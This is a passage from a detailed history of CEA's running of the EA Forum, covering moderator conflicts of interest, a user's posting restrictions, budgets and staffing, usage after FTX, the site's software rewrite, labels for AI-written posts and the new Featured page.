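When CEA took over the Forum in 2017, Wise hoped to find moderators who did not work for CEA. In August 2025 the five moderators still included at least two CEA employees, Toby Tremlett and the head moderator, Sarah Cheng. CEA staff could therefore decide whether a user's criticism of CEA was civil. CEA also paid for moderation work.

The moderators adopted a written policy on conflicts of interest in July 2025, and Cheng (2025) published it that October in *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy*. Moderators must tell the team about their conflicts, and someone else should lead the case if the conflict is large. In cases about CEA, its employees should prefer to let a moderator from outside CEA lead, and the team should "generally err against moderating criticisms of CEA". Cheng planned to defer to the outside moderators, but acknowledged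 that she could always influence a decision, for instance by vetoing it.

This partly answers the objection, since it tells moderators to tolerate more when CEA is the target. But outsiders cannot easily check whether moderators follow it. By default, the team does not announce when a moderator has stepped aside, and some CEA staff can read the appeals. The bans for evasion are poor evidence of bias, particularly the ten-year ban, because that user admitted the conduct. They are also poor evidence of how the moderators would treat a civil critic of CEA whose comments they found tiresome.

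Cheng left CEA in 2026 and handed the moderation team to Tremlett, so a CEA employee still leads it.

### Restrictions without public reasons

Moderators can also restrict users without banning them. The Forum automatically limits people to one comment a day if their recent posts and comments score badly enough. Bouchard (2023) objected to this in December 2025 in *Yarrow's Quick takes*, a running collection of short posts. She had over 1,000 karma but had fallen under the limit after arguing about AI, and needed to earn 25 points on new comments to escape it. She accepted the limit as a way to stop spam from newcomers, but argued that it discouraged established users from voicing unpopular opinions, because people downvote what they disagree with and a few heavily weighted votes can trigger the limit.

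Jason called the limit a "soft suspension". Karma votes are anonymous and need no explanation, which Jason thought reasonable when they only affect a comment's ranking. Jason objected to using them to restrict a person, because a few readers of one thread could then reduce how much everyone hears from that person on every subject, without anyone having to take responsibility. Jason wanted low karma to prompt a moderator's review instead. Another user looked at the downvoted comments and thought many voters had objected to poor reasoning, not only to the opinions.

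By then, human moderators were also reviewing Bouchard's comments. In January 2026, after a temporary restriction, they limited her to two comments a week indefinitely. They did not announce the limit, but Bouchard explained it in a thread later that year, saying that moderators seemed to want less debate and criticism on the Forum.

Several users then asked Tremlett to publish the reasons for such decisions, as moderators used to do. Tremlett replied that the problem was how Bouchard disagreed with people, citing repeated snark and long, unproductive arguments. Tremlett recalled that Bouchard had once written almost a fifth of all the words on the Forum in a week. Tremlett also said that Bouchard's long comments contained misunderstandings that took other people a lot of work to correct, and that a limit would let her contribute without exhausting them. An infrequent user agreed, saying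 they often avoided discussions because they had no time to answer such comments.

Bouchard said she had received only three private messages about the restriction. The first complaint was about snark, and the later explanation was about "unproductive disagreements", overly literal readings and defensiveness. When she asked for examples, Tremlett said there was no time to provide them. She first learned of the complaint about the length and number of her comments from the public thread. Another user argued that if moderators restrict people for spreading misunderstandings, their own opinions will affect whom they restrict, and critics of popular ideas will be most at risk.

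Tremlett had a reasonable case for limiting the volume, and a sanction milder than a ban was appropriate. The explanation was much weaker. By Addison's own standard, a user with two years of posts deserved reasons, and she could hardly change her behaviour without knowing which comments were at fault. According to the handbook, too, moderators should be able to explain their decisions to users.

Tremlett conceded that it was unfair to leave Bouchard to explain the decision to the people she was talking to, and said the team should probably put effort into public notices again. Moderators had been reluctant to post them because a casual private message about a small infraction is less embarrassing than a public one. But private messages also hid work that might have reassured people. Bouchard believed that moderators let users mock each other with the laughing reaction, while Tremlett said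 that almost every known case had led to at least a message from a moderator. Other users could not see those messages, so they could not tell who was right. Tremlett promised to discuss public notices with the other moderators but then had to leave the thread, and a colleague said that nobody else on the team had the capacity to continue it.

One moderator had earlier estimated that users did 99 per cent of the moderation themselves, by voting, commenting and reporting posts, and thought this was right. Sarah Cheng (2026) wrote in *moving on from the ea forum* that by the time she left, she no longer trusted the community to be good at correcting itself. She wanted the Forum to copy LessWrong's rejected-content feature, which puts posts that moderators have rejected on a public page. She expected this to reduce the number of people posting in the short term, but preferred a smaller, healthier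 Forum to a larger one that was more like the rest of the internet.

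## CEA's Forum team and the site's change of direction, 2019 to 2026

For about three years after the 2018 relaunch, JP Addison was the Forum's only developer. CEA's Online Team, which runs the Forum and several other websites, had five members when Sarah Cheng joined as a software engineer in late 2021. It grew over the next year, partly on money from FTX, and peaked at ten in early 2023, a few months after FTX collapsed. These figures come mainly from *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes* (Cheng, 2024) and her later posts:

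| Date | Staff | Annual team budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021 | One developer | Much less than $2 million |
| Late 2021 | 5 people | Much less than $2 million |
| January to March 2023 | 10 people | About $2 million |
| July 2023 | 8 people | About $2 million |
| October 2024 | 6 people | About $1.6 million |
| During 2025 | About 5 FTE, cut to about 2 | – |
| 2026 | A little over 1.5 FTE | – |

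The last two rows count only time spent working on the Forum, in full-time equivalents (FTE). The rows from late 2021 to 2024 count everyone on the team, even those who spent some of their time on other projects.

### What the money bought

Users learned the size of the budget in July 2023, when the team took questions in Lizka's *How much is spent, total, on the EA forum each year?* Staff costs made up three-quarters of it, and the average salary was about $120,000. One user called the site "a glorified subreddit" and pointed out that Reddit's unpaid volunteers handle far more traffic. The team replied that the Forum was better than Reddit for long posts and careful discussion, and that much of its value came from having so many effective altruists in one place. This didn't answer the user's question about what the extra spending had added.

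In *Brief thoughts on CEA's stewardship of the EA Forum*, Sempere (2023), who had written over 100,000 words on the Forum, argued that it had been better in 2018 and 2019, before it had sidebars, pinned posts and features for newcomers. He compared it with Hacker News, which had kept a plain design and three moderators while serving five million users a month. He thought the last $1.5 million of the annual budget did more harm than good.

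Sempere also outlined the best case against his own view. If 500,000 people visit the site in a year, improvements to it keep 1 per cent of them involved in the movement, and each person kept is worth $10,000, the work is worth $50 million. He did not believe the 1 per cent figure, and said that such guesses often turn out to be 0.01 per cent. At that rate the work would be worth $500,000, a quarter of the budget. He advised CEA to go back to about one developer and one content person, and expected a shortage of donations to force it to do so.

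Cheng replied a year later that the budget had been at $2 million for only about six months, and that direct staff costs for the Forum averaged roughly $860,000 a year. She defended some of the new features, especially the front-page section for quick takes, which LessWrong had copied. The team had also modelled the value of one more engineer, using over 100 factors, and the entire 90 per cent confidence interval was above break-even. But CEA's own staff did not fully agree on the model, and CEA had not published it, so outsiders could not check the answer to Sempere's main point.

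### Usage before and after FTX

CEA's undated *Expression of Interest* for a product manager put the Forum's traffic at over a million page views a year, about three times what the volunteers had reported for their second year. The Forum had over 50 per cent more monthly users in September 2022 than in March, as the philosopher William MacAskill promoted his book *What We Owe the Future*. FTX collapsed in November, and people came to the Forum to argue about it.

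The rise did not last. CEA (2023) reported 133,041 hours of engagement in the first half of 2023. One commenter on that update noted that engagement had fallen back to roughly its April 2022 level. Another divided the budget by the hours and got about $7.50 per hour spent on the site. A reply disputed that figure, which is probably too high because the budget also paid for other projects.

Monthly logged-in users fell by 35 per cent, from 5,509 in November 2022 to 3,561 two years later, though starting from the month of the scandal makes the fall look steeper. Applications to EA Global, CEA's main conference series, fell by 42 per cent between 2022 and 2024, which some users took as a sign that interest in the whole movement had shrunk. The comparison is imperfect because CEA had chosen to spend less on events, and traffic to 80,000 Hours had apparently held up.

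AI safety became the Forum's most frequent topic from March 2023, according to *EA EDA looking at Forum trends across 2023*. In *GHD discussion here is slowly dying*, Laing (2026) warned that conversation about global health and development was fading. Tremlett found Laing's graph of comments per post "definitely dismaying".

### Growth at CEA and cuts at the Forum

Cheng became the Forum's interim lead in August 2024. In *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025), she argued that the team had focused too much on software and not enough on the people using it. She wanted staff to spend more time finding authors, running events and steering discussions. She also guessed, with low confidence, that the team was already too small to maintain the site's value.

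The first difficulty readers raised was the tone. One wrote that posting was not much fun, because the Forum sounded like an academic journal and users often downvoted jokes: "Sometimes when I'm posting here I feel a pressure to act like a robot". Others wanted to keep the Forum serious and thought people could find casual conversation on Twitter or Slack. Cheng decided that friendliness was a better aim than fun.

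Her plan soon had to compete with growth as a priority. CEA had avoided trying to expand the movement in 2024, but made growth the centre of its strategy for 2025 and 2026. Its chief executive's two main reasons were that more people would use effective altruism's principles in their careers and donations, and that growth would show funders and potential members that the movement was recovering from FTX. He noted that the community still seemed larger than in 2021, and that CEA's programmes had shrunk only modestly without any effort to expand them. He said CEA would not pursue growth "at all costs", and would watch for damage to the movement's culture and for "goodharting", where people chase a measure until it no longer tracks what they care about.

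CEA (2026) reported that under this strategy, engagement with its programmes grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, exceeding its targets of 7.5 to 10 per cent, while like-for-like spending rose by 0.4 per cent. Over the same year, CEA's core staff grew from 42 to 66, but it cut the Forum team from about 5 FTE to about 2, so Sempere was right about the team's eventual size.

Sarah Cheng gave her own account on 27 July 2026, after leaving for 80,000 Hours. She was proud that her team had met its growth targets and stopped the decline in Forum engagement with far fewer staff. But she thought growth was the wrong goal for the Forum. Engagement was one of the team's main measures, and conflict produced both the most engagement and the worst comments. Technical work had barely affected usage, even when it seemed certain to help, as with the front page that changed more slowly for infrequent visitors.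 In her view, the site needed a steady supply of good writing from a small group of strong contributors.

Cheng did not reject growth in general. She thought it made sense for CEA to help people put effective altruism into practice if the other half of the project, working out how to do the most good, was healthy, but she was not convinced that it was. CEA had promised to guard against goodharting, but she wrote that her own experience had come closer to it than she liked.

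A former manager of CEA's grants to local groups made a broader version of this criticism in 2026. The manager had judged groups largely by whether members went on to take promising jobs, and now thought this had rewarded organisers for steering people towards conclusions CEA already held. The manager also saw few long-standing effective altruists using the Forum. A long-standing effective altruist replied that such people still discussed how to do good, but privately, among themselves.

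Cheng was worried about the quality of the discussion, which CEA's growth figures do not measure because they count people. The steady engagement of 2025 complicates the case for both sides of the older argument about money. It suggests that much of the earlier engineering did little to keep people on the site, as Sempere had suspected, but by Cheng's account a lively quarrel can also keep engagement high.

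### Replacing the software

CEA announced on 29 June 2026 that it was replacing the code the Forum had used since 2018. At the time, it had less than one full-time engineer working on the site. Etherington explained that complications had built up over the years and made even small fixes slow. Hosting was expensive, and server crashes took a long time to fix.

LessWrong, which had shared the old code, moved first. In 2025 it used very large AI-generated changes to convert the code to Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites. CEA also chose Next.js but started from scratch. The developers replace one page at a time, and the site sends each request to either the new system or the old one. The first release covered the home page, the post page and a few minor pages, which received a little over 80 per cent of traffic. Etherington expected the rest to take 12 to 18 months.

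The expected saving on hosting is between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars a year. At the salaries CEA reported in 2023, even the higher figure would pay for only a few months of an engineer's time, so the case for the project depends on making the site easier to maintain. CEA also loses a source of new features by leaving the code it shared with LessWrong. LessWrong's programmers had built features that the Forum could adopt with little extra work, including notifications about a chosen user's comments and footnotes that open in a box on phones.

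Users soon found that the old and new systems did not fully work together. One user could no longer copy posts to LessWrong and investigated with GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model. The likely cause was that the site was sending the login request to the new code, which could not yet handle it. Other users lost their feed settings or the buttons for moving through a series of posts, and one asked for the old font back.

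### Labels for AI-written posts

In January 2026 the team asked for ideas in *What do you want to see from the Forum team this year?* (EA Forum, 2026). One reader wanted a ban on AI text, saying it was vague and repetitive and made it hard to tell whether the ideas were the author's own. Another had suggested more casual posts to make newcomers feel welcome, but withdrew the idea after seeing how much AI-generated material was arriving.

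The *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026), first published on 7 May, required authors to state at the top of a post if a large language model (LLM) had written substantial parts of it. They did not have to disclose using one for research, feedback or copy-editing. Tremlett rejected a ban because some writers found the models useful and some readers did not mind the results. He did not want to rely on karma alone either, because he had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a few bullet points' worth of ideas, and readers had to spend time on them to find this out.

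Authors objected to where the notice had to go as much as to the duty to disclose. One said that an essay's first line should draw the reader in, and that a warning there implied the author had done something slightly shameful. Tremlett admitted that he wanted to discourage AI drafting a little. Another user objected that someone could copy a model's bad reasoning in their own words and disclose nothing, while an author who had checked every claim and revised the text with a model many times would need a warning. Others compared AI drafting to ghostwriting, which researchers already use without much complaint.

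Laing replied on behalf of readers who cared who had written a text. He said karma could deal with bad arguments but could not show whether he was talking to a person. He compared disclosure to the ingredients list on a food packet. A critic replied that shoppers need the list because they cannot see what is in the food, whereas readers can judge a text by reading it. That is true of an argument's quality, but it does not address Laing's wish for human conversation or the time Tremlett was trying to save.

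The rule lasted eight weeks. Careful authors added unnecessary notices, and people who posted low-effort generated text claimed to have edited it heavily. Moderators had been checking posts with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, and Tremlett judged it "remarkably accurate". On 3 July he dropped compulsory disclosure for posts. The site now scans each new post and either leaves it unlabelled or labels it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". Comments and quick takes get no labels, though the team would still like authors to disclose AI use there.

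Tremlett set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would go unlabeled. Authors can see their result by saving a draft and ask moderators to correct it. These are sensible precautions, since he gave no error rate and detectors had disagreed in at least one earlier moderation case. The labels also remove the incentive to write a misleading notice. But they are based only on the wording, so an author who rewrites a model's mistaken research by hand will get no label.

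### The Featured page

Tremlett expected more weak posts as CEA recruited new people and AI made writing easier. He thought picking out the best posts would take less work than removing all the poor ones. The Forum therefore added a second home page, Featured, on 28 July 2026. The old front page remained as "New & Upvoted", and logged-in users could choose either as their default.

A featured post must be engaging, clear and honest. It must also contain an argument or information that could change how an impartial altruist uses their money, time or career. The author can disagree with effective altruism but has to engage with its way of thinking. Tremlett expected moderators to choose about six posts a week, and at first chose them himself.

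Readers' votes would add about two more posts a week. To limit the effect of moderators' biases, almost any post with more than 100 karma also appears on the page. This route excludes Community posts, announcements, updates from organisations and calls to take part in something, although moderators can still feature them. Tremlett thought Community posts already got enough attention, and wanted the page to hold writing that would stay useful.

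The exclusions matter most for criticism of CEA. Tremlett acknowledged that many such posts would not qualify because they concern the movement and are unlikely to redirect resources, though one that argued for funding a rival platform could. This follows from his criteria, but it means that a CEA employee decides which criticism of CEA to feature, and high ratings from readers do not automatically get a post featured. Tremlett invited users to challenge him if they thought he was getting it wrong.

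One user feared an echo chamber, in which popular posts would gain still more readers and others would disappear. The user acknowledged a personal stake, having asked many questions that were unlikely to be featured. Featuring posts that reach 100 karma does favour those that are already popular. Selection by hand can help less popular posts, and Tremlett told another user that he had featured a specialist post of a kind that usually gets little karma and drops out of view. A third reader pointed out that fewer posts might reach 100 karma if visitors no longer saw them by default.

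Readers also disliked the large pictures, and the team soon added a plain list. After a trial of a few weeks, Toby Tremlett announced that the page would stay, citing a graph of the results, and began collecting ideas for a second version.

### New leadership and an unfinished strategy

Tremlett now runs the site as Forum Product Lead. Rory Fenton, CEA's director of strategy, became interim head of the Online Team when Cheng left. CEA has let the team stop treating growth as the Forum's main aim, and Tremlett's best guess at a replacement was to measure "mind changes". Mind changes are much harder to count than visits, but they fit the purpose of the Featured page, which is to help people revise their priorities for good reasons. Readers can already mark a comment as having changed their mind, though these marks cover only the changes that readers notice and choose to report, and don't show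 whether the reasons were good.

In a comment on Cheng's farewell, long-time user Ben West described the kind of effect the team hopes for. West wrote that a 2026 Forum event on "unawareness", the problem of acting without being able to foresee all the possible consequences, had prompted more thought about West's own work than perhaps any other online event that year.

Tremlett promised to explain the new direction and publish precise measures, but had done neither by the end of August. Tremlett expected to be away for most of September and to release the second version of the Featured page around the end of that month or in early October. CEA was also preparing to hire another content manager. Sarah Cheng thought the plan that shrank her team had left out the work of figuring out how to do the most good, and she expected CEA's strategy from 2027 to start covering it.
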